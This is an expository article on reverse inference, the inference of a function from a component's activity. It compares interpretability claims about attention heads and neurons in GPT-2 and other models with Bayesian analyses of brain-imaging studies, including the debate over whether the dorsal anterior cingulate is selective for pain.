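# Reverse inference in interpretability: how far published studies support a claim about what a model component does

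## Claims about components, and the two directions of inference

Reverse inference means concluding that a particular function is at work in a system because a certain part of the system is active. The term comes from brain imaging. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), the psychologist Poldrack complained of an epidemic of such reasoning in the discussion sections of brain-scanning papers. Researchers now make the same inference in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behavior by its internal parts and computations. For example, one group reports that part of a language model copies names. Another group later finds the same part active on a new task and concludes that the model must be copying names there too. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi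 and colleagues (2024) argue that interpretability is repeating problems cognitive neuroscience has already faced, and they cite Poldrack on the difficulty of inferring function from recordings.

### The parts of a language model

The models are mostly transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token position. Each layer reads from this vector and adds to it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token that might come next. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the transformer GPT-2 small continues the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences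 of this type, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

An attention head moves information from one token position to another. At each position, it assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones, reads mainly from those with high weight, and writes a transformed version of what it read into the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. At the final "to" in the Mary sentence, a few heads in the late layers put most of their weight on "Mary" and write a vector that raises the logit of "Mary". Wang and colleagues call these name mover heads.

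A neuron is a single unit in the other kind of layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Its value, the activation, rises on some inputs and stays low on others. A hypothetical neuron for first names would fire at "Mary" and at both occurrences of "John". Some early work took single neurons as the natural unit of study, but many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, reports the same problem with attention heads.

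Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to find better units. An SAE is a small two-layer network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder is trained to rebuild the original vector from the nonzero ones. Each entry in the list is a feature, with its own direction in the space of activations. The method is based on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model can pack more concepts into a vector than the vector has dimensions, provided that only a few of the concepts occur at once. For the Mary sentence, researchers might hope to find a feature that switches on at the second "John" and means "this name has come up before". The method assumes that each feature has a single meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions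 for Causal Claims* (2026) reports that prominent SAE papers did not formally state several of their assumptions, including this one.

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together account for some behaviour. Wang and colleagues describe a circuit for the Mary sentence with 26 attention heads in seven groups. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) use that signal to turn the name movers' attention away from "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name, "Mary".

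### Probes, ablation and patching

A probe tests whether a property can be read from the activations. To build one for the example, a researcher would collect many sentences of the same form, half beginning "When Mary and John" and half "When John and Mary", and vary the names. The researcher would then record the activations at the final position and train a small classifier on them to predict whether the answer is the name that came first or second. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the activations at that position contain this information.

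In ablation, researchers remove a component and check what the model then gets wrong. The crudest method is to set a head's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the head's average output. They instead replaced the output with its average over sentences built from the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Claire gave a drink to". This average keeps the information that a name belongs in this position, but not which name it is. They measured the damage by the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which averaged 3.56 in the intact model.

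Activation patching also overwrites a component, but with its activation from one particular other input. The researcher runs the model on the sentence about Anna, Paul and Claire, saves the output of one head, and inserts that output while the model processes the Mary sentence. If "Mary" loses much of its lead over "John", the answer depends on something the head was contributing. Wang and colleagues used a refinement called path patching, in which the inserted activation reaches only selected later parts of the model. When they let it reach the logits directly, patching three heads, the name movers, caused especially large drops in the logit difference. Patching two other heads raised the logit difference, so in the intact model those heads reduce the correct name's lead.

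### What a function claim can mean

A function claim is the statement that a component performs a named function, for example that a head copies names. Sharkey and colleagues note that a description of a component's role can cover what makes the component active, what its activity brings about further on in the model, or preferably both. To compare a claim with its evidence one has to cut more finely than that. With X for the function, and a head in the Mary sentence as the case, the claim may be any of these:

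- The head responds to X. It becomes active when there is a name to copy.
- The head carries information about X. A probe can tell from its output which name is the answer.
- The head is needed for X. Without it the model names the recipient less reliably.
- The head computes X. It takes in a name at one position and puts out the same name as a prediction.
- The head computes only X. It copies names and does nothing else, whatever the text.

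*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that is present in a model from information that the model uses. It also distinguishes a component's relevance to a behaviour from the operation that the component carries out. Both differences are large in practice. Suppose a probe can predict from one layer's activations whether a chatbot will refuse a request. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), this shows that refusal is decodable at that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. An earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both the probed activations and the refusal.

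A head can carry information about a task and be necessary for it without computing what its label suggests. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) looked for the heads that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model uses to add and subtract clock times. Removing five of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right answers by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of question. Putting back the leading head's normal output, at the prompt positions only, restored 82% of the loss, and information about the task could be read from the head's activations. Quirke then moved that head's activation from an addition prompt into a matched subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the sum by 1.209, as it should if the head held the instruction to add. But an activation from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338, so the head was transferring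 the general context of the prompt rather than the operation.

The evidence on the name movers goes further, because Wang and colleagues tested the copying itself. They took the model's internal representation of a name, passed it through the matrix that determines what the head writes, and checked whether the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was there more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is evidence for "computes", but it doesn't show that these heads are strictly needed, since GPT-2 small also contains backup name movers that take over the copying when researchers knock out the regular ones.

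The claim that a component "computes only X" is the hardest version to establish, because it covers every text the model might be given. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) surveys all 144 heads of GPT-2 small using each head's ten most salient SAE features, and warns that a head with several roles may appear to have only one if that role is more salient than the others.

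### Forward and reverse inference

Forward inference runs from the function to the component. A researcher picks a task that involves the function and finds out which components are active or needed in it. The work on the Mary sentence is of this kind, and so is the usual inference in brain imaging, which Poldrack puts as: if cognitive process X is engaged, then brain area Z is active. Reverse inference starts from the component's activity or importance in a new case and concludes that its reported function is at work there. (Reverse engineering, a common name for taking a network apart and working out what each part does, is a different thing.) Poldrack breaks the reverse pattern into three steps, which come to this:

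1. In the present study, area Z was active during task A.
2. In other studies, area Z was active when process X was supposedly engaged.
3. So the activity of Z in the present study shows that task A engages process X.

One of his examples is a scanning study of rats. The striatum, a region that earlier work had tied to reward, was more active when mother rats suckled their pups than when they received cocaine, and the experimenters concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine". For an attention head the pattern reads:

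1. In the present study, head H was active while the model did task A.
2. In other studies, head H was active when the model was copying a name.
3. So the model is copying a name in task A.

"Active" needs a definition here, since a head writes something at every position. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) counts a head as active on a token if it makes a significant contribution to the residual stream there, and dormant if its contribution is minimal. Other definitions use the attention weights or the effect of removing the head. Whether a head counts as active can also depend on the text. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) cites an experiment in which how much zeroing a head hurt performance depended on whether the model was reading Wikipedia or GitHub. Interpretability researchers can also replace "active" with "needed" in both premises, because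 they can ablate at will and brain researchers mostly cannot. This strengthens the premises but not the inference from them to the conclusion.

That step is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, which infers P from Q and "if P then Q". Rain comes with clouds, but a cloudy day may well be dry. Poldrack points out that the argument would be valid if area Z were active if and only if process X were engaged. Forward inference provides the "if" half of this condition, that the head is active whenever the model copies a name. But the conclusion depends on the head being active at no other time, which is the "only if" half. No number of name-copying tasks can establish this, because it concerns all the other tasks.

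Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, report a case in which both premises hold and the conclusion is false. They found the Mary circuit again in a larger model, GPT-2 medium, and then gave that model a different task, in which the prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and asks for the colour of the pencil. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 were the same in both tasks, including most of the mover heads that make the final copy. Someone who knew these heads only from the first task would have inferred that the model was copying a name, but the prompt contains no names. A broader label, that the heads copy whatever they attend to, fits both tasks and is roughly how Merullo and colleagues describe them, but it supports only the weaker inference that the model is copying something.

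Researchers can measure how often the "only if" half fails. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) took the claim that a neuron represents a concept to mean that it activates on all and only the strings that fit the concept. They tested 300 of the best-scoring explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the test strings that fitted their explanations, and only 50% of the strings they fired on fitted. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" did not fire on one instance of "Thursday" but did fire in a sentence about Philadelphia.

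Poldrack still saw some value in reverse inference. It can suggest hypotheses, and a component's activity may raise the probability that a function is engaged without proving that it is.

### Support for a claim, and licence to use it

How well studies support a claim about a component's function is therefore a separate question from how far the claim lets us infer that function in a new case. The answers can differ widely, as they do for successor heads. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, gave this name to attention heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "first" into "second". They take a token such as "Monday", compute from the model's weights what the head would output if it attended only to that token, and check whether "Tuesday" scores higher than every other day. To count as a successor head, a head must pass this test for more than half of the tokens from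 eight sequences, including numbers, months and letters.

The claim that these heads increment has good support. Gould and colleagues found them in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. They could also predict how a head would respond to an intervention, which makes the claim hard to dispute. When they took the model's representation of "fifth", subtracted the component for five and added the one for seven, the head's top choice among the ordinals was "eighth".

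They then examined what the successor head of one model, Pythia-1.4B, does in ordinary text. In 128 random passages from the model's training data, they found the places where ablating the head made the next-token prediction worse, and sorted these by what the head was doing. Succession accounted for 38.2% of the head's total benefit. Much of the rest came from completing acronyms, copying earlier tokens, and predicting a member of a sequence later than the next one. Their sorting rules left 28.7% unexplained. Even if all of that were succession, about a third of the head's benefit would come from something else, and a reader who inferred succession from the head's importance in a new passage would be wrong about that third.

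## Reverse inference as a problem of probability

Poldrack restated reverse inference in terms of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. With this restatement, one can identify the few numbers that determine how much a successor head's importance in a new passage should raise one's confidence that the model is performing succession there.

### Prior and likelihood ratio

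Let X be the statement that a function is engaged, and Z the observation that a component (for Poldrack, a brain area) is active. P(X), the prior, is the probability of X before anyone has looked at the component. P(X | Z), the posterior, is the probability of X given that the component is active. According to Bayes' theorem,

P(X | Z) = P(Z | X) × P(X) / P(Z).

P(Z) is the base rate: how often the component is active across all cases, whatever the function involved. The theorem applies equally to the possibility that the function is not engaged:

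P(not X | Z) = P(Z | not X) × P(not X) / P(Z).

Dividing the upper equation by the lower one cancels P(Z) and leaves the odds form:

P(X | Z) / P(not X | Z) = [P(Z | X) / P(Z | not X)] × [P(X) / P(not X)].

The odds of a statement are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.75 is the same as odds of 3 to 1. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio (here also called the Bayes factor). This ratio is how often the component is active when the function is engaged, divided by how often it is active when the function is not engaged, and it measures the component's selectivity. The component's base rate of activity still matters, because a component that is active nearly all the time is active about as often without the function as with it, so its ratio is close to 1.

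Poldrack illustrates the theorem with the weather. Suppose it rains on 20% of days and the sky is cloudy on 30%, including every rainy day. Clouds then appear on only one dry day in eight, so the likelihood ratio is 8. The prior odds of rain are 1 to 4, and a cloudy sky raises them to 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67. In a climate with the same amount of rain but clouds on 90% of days, every rainy day would still be cloudy, so the forward inference from rain to clouds would be just as good. But the likelihood ratio would drop to about 1.1, and a cloudy sky would raise the probability of rain only from 0.20 to 0.22.

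Mouraux and Iannetti (2018), in *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain*, distinguish selectivity, which is a matter of degree, from specificity, which is all or nothing. A brain response specific to pain would never occur without pain, which is the "only if" half of the argument. They argue that nobody can demonstrate specificity in practice, since that would mean testing every condition in which pain is absent. To calculate a likelihood ratio, researchers need to estimate how often the response occurs without pain, which is less demanding than showing that it never does.

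That estimate also depends on the mix of tasks used to make it. "Not X" covers everything else the brain might be doing, so P(Z | not X) is an average over those activities, weighted by how common each is. The ratio of P(Z | X) to P(Z | not X) for the same area can therefore be high in one mix of tasks and low in another.

### Broca's area

Poldrack applied the calculation to the familiar inference that activity in Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe, indicates language processing. He used BrainMap, a database of published imaging results that in September 2005 held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. Each comparison is coded by the kind of behaviour it concerns. He centred a cube 20 mm wide on a point that an earlier study had found active when people processed either the sound or the meaning of words, and counted the comparisons with activation inside the cube.

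| | Language | Not language |
|---|---|---|
| Activated | 166 | 199 |
| Not activated | 703 | 2,154 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 |

The area was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons, a rate of about 0.19, and in 199 of 2,353 other comparisons, a rate of about 0.085. The likelihood ratio is 2.3. If the odds that a task involved language were even beforehand, seeing the activation raises them to 2.3 to 1, a probability of 0.69. Poldrack cites a convention, attributed to the statistician Jeffreys, that treats Bayes factors from 1 to 3 as weak evidence, 3 to 10 as moderate and above 10 as strong. By that standard, a ratio of 2.3 makes activity in this well-known language area weak evidence that a task involves language.

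Even odds are also a generous prior. As Poldrack points out, researchers mostly use reverse inference for processes that their task does not manipulate directly, and the prior for these is low. If the prior is instead the share of language comparisons in the database, 869 of 3,222 or about 0.27, the posterior is 0.45, so language remains less likely than not. The table gives the same figure directly, because 166 of the 365 comparisons with activation were language comparisons. With a prior of 0.1, the posterior is only 0.20, and raising the posterior to 0.9 would require a likelihood ratio of 81.

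A missing activation is even weaker evidence. The area was inactive in 81% of the language comparisons and 92% of the others, a ratio of 0.88. A researcher who started from even odds and saw no activation would lower the probability of language only to 0.47.

Poldrack then varied the size of the cube. The next table lists his Bayes factors and the posteriors each one produces from three priors.

| Width of cube | Bayes factor | Prior 0.1 | Prior 0.27 | Prior 0.5 |
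|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 4.5 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 12 mm | 2.4 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| 20 mm | 2.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 40 mm | 1.7 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.63 |

Smaller regions are more selective, but their ratios are less certain because fewer comparisons fall inside a small cube. Researchers usually use "Broca's area" to mean a large region. One standard atlas gives the corresponding cortex a volume of 20,104 cubic millimetres, about the size of a 28 mm cube, so Poldrack expects many everyday reverse inferences to fall near the weak end of the table.

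One limit he names is that BrainMap's labels are coarse. The database divides "language" only into orthography, phonology, semantics, speech and syntax, while a psychologist may want to infer something much narrower, such as the retrieval of a word's sound. The table therefore supports only the inference that a study was about language, which is less than most authors want. The other limit is that the database contains only part of the literature, and he leaves open how far the selection of entries distorts the estimates.

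If all 3,222 comparisons were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 2.3 would run from about 1.9 to 2.7. The true uncertainty is larger because the database averages more than four comparisons per paper, and comparisons from one paper often share participants, equipment and methods of analysis.

Experimenters can raise the prior, though they cannot make a brain area more selective. Poldrack's example is a study in which Greene and colleagues scanned people as they considered moral dilemmas. From activity in several areas, they inferred that personal dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save others, engage emotion. They also timed the answers. People took longer to call the act appropriate than inappropriate in personal dilemmas, while the opposite was true in impersonal ones. If slow approval is a sign of emotional conflict, the response times make emotion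 more probable before anyone looks at the scans, so the same brain activity leads to a higher posterior.

### Neurosynth

Poldrack had to search BrainMap by hand for one area and one function. In 2011 Yarkoni, Poldrack and three colleagues introduced Neurosynth, an online system that makes such estimates automatically for the whole brain. As Calzavarini and Cevolani explain in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, the software extracts from each published article the locations of the reported activations and the terms that occur more than once per thousand words, such as "pain" or "working memory". For any location and term, Neurosynth estimates P(Z | X) as the proportion of articles using the term that report activation there, and P(Z | not X) as the proportion of articles without the term that do. It then uses Bayes' theorem to calculate a posterior from these estimates, with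 a default prior of 0.5 for every term.

With a prior of 0.5, the prior odds are 1, so the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio. A Neurosynth posterior of 0.80 is therefore equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 4. Yarkoni (2015), in *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain*, explains that, read strictly, the posterior means that if exactly half of all articles used the word "pain", learning that an article reports activation at this location would raise the probability that it uses the word from 50% to 80%. It doesn't mean that four out of five people with activity there were in pain. Yarkoni calls it "something of a leap" to go from words in abstracts to processes in people's heads, though he thinks the leap is defensible in most cases.

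Neurosynth also reports a Z-score for each location and term, which measures how many standard errors the observed association lies from no association. The Z-score grows with both the strength of the association and the number of studies. A public dispute centred on the difference between a Z-score and a likelihood ratio.

### The dispute over the dorsal anterior cingulate

Researchers have linked the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the brain, to pain, executive control, the monitoring of conflicts between responses, and the detection of whatever stands out (salience). Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, argued that researchers disagreed about the area's function because they relied on forward inference. Many tasks activate the area, and each research group had taken its own task as a guide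 to what the area does. Lieberman and Eisenberger proposed to settle the question by reverse inference, using the 10,903 studies then in Neurosynth.

They began with 21 terms. In the forward maps, terms from all four groups showed some activity in the area. In the reverse maps, only "pain", "painful" and "noxious" covered most of it. They then chose eight evenly spaced points along the area's midline and compared four terms there: "pain" (410 studies), "executive" (531), "conflict" (246) and "salience" (222). Pain passed their Z-score threshold of 3.1 at seven points, conflict at one, and the other two terms at none. At each of those seven points, pain also had a significantly higher Z-score than the other three terms. Its highest was 11.98, close to the 13.30 for "visual" in the visual cortex. When they searched all of Neurosynth's psychological terms, "pain" ranked first at six of the eight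 points. They concluded that "the best interpretation of dACC activity is in terms of pain processes".

Yarkoni, who had created Neurosynth, replied within days of the paper's publication. He agreed that parts of the area respond more often in pain studies than in most others, and said that the 2011 article on Neurosynth had reported this. He also accepted that the 2011 article had mislabelled a spot outside the area as the dorsal anterior cingulate. But he denied that a preference for pain showed selectivity for it. He argued that comparing pain with three other terms was not enough when Neurosynth held more than 3,000, and that a higher rate of activation for pain than for conflict would not show that conflict doesn't activate the area.

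His main objection concerned the Z-scores, and an invented database of 10,000 studies illustrates it. Term A appears in 400 of the studies, and 20% of those report activation at some location, compared with 10% of the rest. Term B appears in 40 studies, and 25% of those report activation there, compared with 10% of the rest. The likelihood ratio is 2 for term A and 2.5 for term B, so activation is better evidence for B. Yet the Z-score is about 6.4 for A and 3.1 for B, because A appears in ten times as many studies.

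Lieberman and Eisenberger chose Z-scores because small samples can inflate posteriors. Sample size can't explain all of their result, because "executive" had more studies than "pain" and still scored far lower. They also report that their comparison of the four terms looked much the same in posteriors as in Z-scores. Pain's lead over the other three terms at these points is therefore probably real. Their ranking of pain against the whole vocabulary is less reliable, because terms with few studies have little chance of a high Z-score.

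When Yarkoni ranked the terms by posterior instead, "pain" no longer came first over most of the area. At one location the top terms were "experiencing" (86%), "pain" (82%) and "empathic" (81%), which correspond to likelihood ratios of about 6.1, 4.6 and 4.3. At another they were "aversive", "anxiety disorders" and "conditioned", with "pain" some way below. These rankings are uncertain too, since Yarkoni accepts that posteriors for rare terms vary widely by chance. He suggests withholding judgement on such terms until there are more data, which leaves open whether "pain" ranks first.

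He also compared pain with other terms, using only studies that involved one term but not the other. Pain activated the area significantly more often than emotion or touch, but not more often than salience, fear or autonomic control, the regulation of functions such as heart rate. The comparisons therefore provide no evidence that the area responds more often to pain than to those last three. They also don't show that it responds equally often to them, because a comparison of only a few hundred studies could easily miss a real difference.

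Another bias would remain whichever statistic was used. Experimenters can reliably cause intense pain with a device attached to someone's arm, while studies of emotion often rely on pictures that disturb people only mildly. Even if the area played the same part in pain and emotion, pain studies would report activation there more often.

Lieberman and Eisenberger answered at length on Lieberman's blog, and Yarkoni responded with a second post, *Still not selective*. In April 2016 the journal that had published the original paper printed a letter by ten researchers, including Poldrack and Yarkoni. The letter, *Pain in the ACC?* (Wager, Atlas and colleagues, 2016), cites single-neuron recordings showing that only a small minority of cells in the area respond to pain. Wager and colleagues also did a recount by hand. They took one of the points that Lieberman and Eisenberger had found highly selective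 for pain, listed the 647 studies in Neurosynth with activation within 8 mm of it, and read the titles and abstracts of the first 240 to identify their topics. Of these, 12% concerned pain, half concerned cognition, and a fifth concerned social or emotional processes. Wager and colleagues put pain on a par here with language, emotion, attention and memory.

The odds form shows that much of the gap between these figures and the original claim comes from the prior. Calzavarini and Cevolani, citing Yarkoni, report that pain occurs in 3.5% of the imaging studies and memory in 16%. Going from 3.5% to 12% takes a likelihood ratio of about 3.8, so activation at this point nearly quadruples the odds of a pain study. If memory also ends up near 12%, as the letter implies, its ratio is about 0.7, and activation makes a memory study slightly less likely. The calculation is rough, because the 3.5% and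 16% come from automatic counts of terms and the 12% from human readers. Still, a ratio of 3.8 would appear in Neurosynth as a posterior of 79%, close to the 82% that Yarkoni found for pain at a nearby location.

Torre, Lieberman, Eisenberger and a colleague answered the letter in *Reply to Wager et al* (2016), whose subtitle stresses "posterior probabilities with fair priors". Which prior is fair depends on the question. In their original paper, Lieberman and Eisenberger had welcomed Neurosynth's even prior because it prevents frequent terms from overwhelming rare ones. An even prior makes sense for comparing how selective an area is for different functions, since the popularity of a research topic has no bearing on selectivity. It doesn't help someone who sees activity in a new scan and wants to know whether the person was in pain. That question needs a prior for the particular person and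 task, and neither 50% nor 3.5% is likely to be right.

The argument failed because it treated a high test statistic as high selectivity. A Z-score of 11.98 leaves almost no doubt that the likelihood ratio for pain is above 1, but it doesn't measure how far above. Ratios of 3.8 and 4.6 are both moderate evidence by Jeffreys's convention, and several other terms reach similar values. Lieberman and Eisenberger had warned that, because of the even prior, a posterior of 0.82 is not an 82% chance that the activation came from a pain study, but their conclusion still treats activity in the area as a sign of pain. Calzavarini and Cevolani quote Yarkoni as saying that one can conclude "almost nothing" about pain from significant activation there in a particular study.

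Even a ratio of 3.8 may overstate how specific the area's activity is to pain, because many of the studies that count as "not pain" involve nothing startling or unpleasant. Mouraux and Iannetti argue that a fair test needs painless stimuli that are as unpleasant, salient and relevant to behaviour as painful ones. They report that sounds and touches as salient as a painful heat pulse produce very similar large-scale responses, and that patients born unable to feel pain show a virtually identical pattern across the regions once known as the "pain matrix". With such controls, the ratio for these responses would be close to 1. As an example of skipping this check, they cite a brain-scanning study's press release, which claimed that newborns experience pain as adults do because their brains "light up in a very similar way", a conclusion that would follow only if the activity were specific to pain.

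### What defenders of reverse inference propose

Calzavarini and Cevolani consider Yarkoni's verdict too pessimistic. They think the dispute shows that the field has not agreed on how to measure an activation's support for a hypothesis. Yarkoni ranked terms by posterior probability, whereas Poldrack had used the Bayes factor, and the two measures can rank terms differently. In the recount at the cingulate, for example, pain and memory have roughly equal posterior probabilities, but pain has by far the higher Bayes factor. The posterior is the right measure for finding the most probable explanation, and the Bayes factor for finding how much evidence the activation itself contributes.

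They also distinguish accepting a hypothesis from finding one worth testing, for which a modest likelihood ratio may be enough. In one of their examples, Pauli and colleagues used Neurosynth to search for functions linked to parts of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that most researchers had associated with reward and movement. The search linked one part, the posterior caudate, to working memory and arithmetic. Earlier work had largely overlooked this link because studies of these functions mainly reported activity in the cortex. If the suggested link is wrong, further experiments can show that with little lost.

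A more ambitious defence computes the probabilities over a different set of cases. Calzavarini and Cevolani survey several proposals, including one by Hutzler (2014) to make every term in Bayes' theorem conditional on the task. Poldrack had already noted that the prior depends on the task, but left this out of his formula for simplicity. Hutzler's change also affects the likelihood ratio. As an invented example, suppose that an area is active in 60% of cases in which people sound out words, and in 30% of all other cases across every kind of experiment. The ratio is 2, which raises an even prior to 0.67. If we count only reading tasks, and the area is active in just 10% of those in which people recognise words without sounding them out, the ratio becomes 6 and the same prior rises to 0.86. The area's responses to music or pain no longer matter, because the reading tasks involve neither.

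This is a sound answer to the complaint that an area "does everything", and it explains how a reverse inference can be strong in a narrow setting and weak in general. But it requires knowing both rates for the task in question. Researchers are least likely to know them when an activation is unexpected, which is when Poldrack found that they most often resort to reverse inference. Narrowing the setting also doesn't help if the area is active in every reading task, with or without sounding out, because the ratio within reading tasks is then 1, however high it was across the whole database.

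According to Calzavarini and Cevolani, Machery (2014) does without priors and would ask only how probable the activation is under one specific hypothesis compared with another. A psychologist choosing between pain and emotion as explanations of cingulate activity needs P(Z | pain) and P(Z | emotion), but need not estimate an average over everything else the brain might do. In Yarkoni's direct comparisons, which have this form, the activity favours pain over emotion but does not separate pain from fear. The method shows which of two hypotheses the activity supports better, but not whether either is probable. Lieberman and Eisenberger's comparison of pain with three rivals would have been reasonable evidence against those rivals, but it could not show what the area is for, because a hypothesis outside the comparison might explain the activity better.

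Researchers can also test rival theories without relying on any area's selectivity. Henson (2006), in *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging*, a companion to Poldrack's article, describes a dispute over whether recognising a word involves one memory process or two. His group scanned people as they judged whether they remembered seeing a word before or just knew that they had. A region in the posterior cingulate was more active for "remember" judgements, and one in the right frontal lobe was more active for "know" judgements. Henson took this reversal as evidence that the two judgements differ in more than the strength of a single memory signal, an inference that does not depend on what either region normally does. He uses "forward inference" for this kind of test between theories as well as for the search for active areas.

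But even this conclusion depended on which theories were considered. In a later experiment, Henson and his colleagues asked people how confident they were, and the frontal region was most active for uncertain answers, whether the word was old or new. A single memory signal, with extra checking when the signal was close to the borderline, could therefore explain the activity in both regions. Henson adds that an unambiguous reverse inference would require a one-to-one match between regions and functions.

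The remaining defence replaces the single area with the pattern of activity across the brain. Functions that activate the same area may still differ elsewhere, and a combination of areas can have a much higher likelihood ratio than any one of them. *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* (Rubin, Koyejo and colleagues, 2017) describes a statistical model trained on Neurosynth's more than 11,000 studies to find 200 topics, each a set of words tied to locations in the brain. The model can translate a whole-brain image into likely words, and a user can make its prior depend on the task by supplying text about the experiment. Activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area, can then be evidence of language in one context and of emotion regulation or response inhibition in another. However, only about half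 of the topics were clearly interpretable, and Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that inferences from such databases are coarse and highly uncertain.

Varoquaux, Schwartz and colleagues (2018), in *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping*, gave up some breadth for better data. They collected almost 7,000 activation maps from 837 people in 30 studies, labelled the 196 experimental conditions with a common set of terms, and trained classifiers to predict the terms from the maps. One layer of classifiers learned to separate closely related conditions, such as faces and places, and another combined the results to decide which terms applied. To check that the classifiers had not just learned features specific to particular experiments, they repeatedly held back three whole studies and tested on those. They report that the method could identify the terms even for tasks absent from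 the training data.

The cingulate claim lacked this kind of test, which measures how often a reverse inference is right in new cases. How much the test can show depends on the labels and the controls. Nearly all the labels name something people saw, heard or moved, such as faces, digits or the right hand, which is easier to verify than a hidden process such as conflict monitoring. The main exceptions are calculation and language. A classifier for pain would also need data on the painless but equally salient stimuli that Mouraux and Iannetti describe. Without them, it could learn to detect salience and still appear to detect pain.

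## How selective model components are

The likelihood ratio works the same way for part of a language model as for a brain area. If a hypothetical attention head were active in 60% of the cases where the model copies earlier text and in 10% of all other cases, its ratio would be 6, well above the 2.3 that Poldrack calculated for Broca's area. But if the model copied in only 5% of cases, then 50 out of 1,000 cases would involve copying, and the head would be active in 30 of those and in 95 of the other 950. Inferring copying from the head's activity would therefore be correct in only 30 of 125 cases, or 24%.

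The probability of copying is low mainly because the head is active in 10% of other cases. If that figure were 1%, the ratio would be 60 and the probability would rise to 76%. A head with several functions tends to be active often outside any one of them, so the number of functions components have is a first indication of how selective they are.

### How many jobs a component does

A component can seem to have only one function because researchers have looked at too little text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes this effect in BERT, an early transformer. The sentences that most strongly activated a neuron often shared an obvious theme, but the theme could change when researchers searched a different dataset. Blind annotators found an average of 2.5 patterns per neuron across four datasets. One cause is that common datasets cover only a narrow part of possible English,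 so the top sentences from any one of them can look uniform even if the neuron responds to much else.

Merullo and colleagues found 25 heads in GPT-2 medium that are used in both the name task and the colour task. The model has 384 heads, and two random sets as large as these circuits would share only about two. Merullo and colleagues take the reuse as a hopeful sign that a fairly small stock of general parts may explain much of what a model does. But it makes reverse inference harder, because each additional task that uses a head makes the head's activity less informative about which task is under way. How much less depends on the mix of tasks, because not all tasks share heads. In GPT-2 small, the circuit that picks a later year to complete a range of dates has essentially no heads in common with the name circuit.

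The colour task also shows that a head can be active without helping the model. The inhibition heads, which steer the mover heads away from the wrong name in the first task, attended strongly to colour words in the second. But they spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one, and overwriting their output slightly improved the model's answers. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and one other to attend only to the wrong colours, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. The heads could evidently still inhibit, but a researcher who inferred from their activity in the unmodified model that inhibition was helping it answer would have been wrong.

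The broadest evidence from this period is the 2024 inspection of GPT-2 small, cited earlier for its warning about heads with one salient role. The researchers trained an SAE for each layer on the concatenated outputs of its 12 heads. Each feature's direction therefore divides into 12 slices, one per head, whose lengths indicate how strongly each head writes the feature. For each of the 144 heads, the researchers took the ten features with the strongest slices and looked for a common theme. In 14 heads all ten features were related, making these heads candidates for having a single job. Another eight had only one or two exceptions, and four seemed to have exactly two jobs. The researchers estimated that over 90% of the heads have at least two jobs.

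They tested this directly on a head in the eleventh layer whose features suggested that it both copied numbers and completed web addresses. They wrote artificial prompts for each task and removed the layer's heads one at a time. On both tasks, removing this head did clearly more harm than removing any other. Separate prompts were essential because, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out, ablating a head with several functions shows that the head is important but not which function it was serving.

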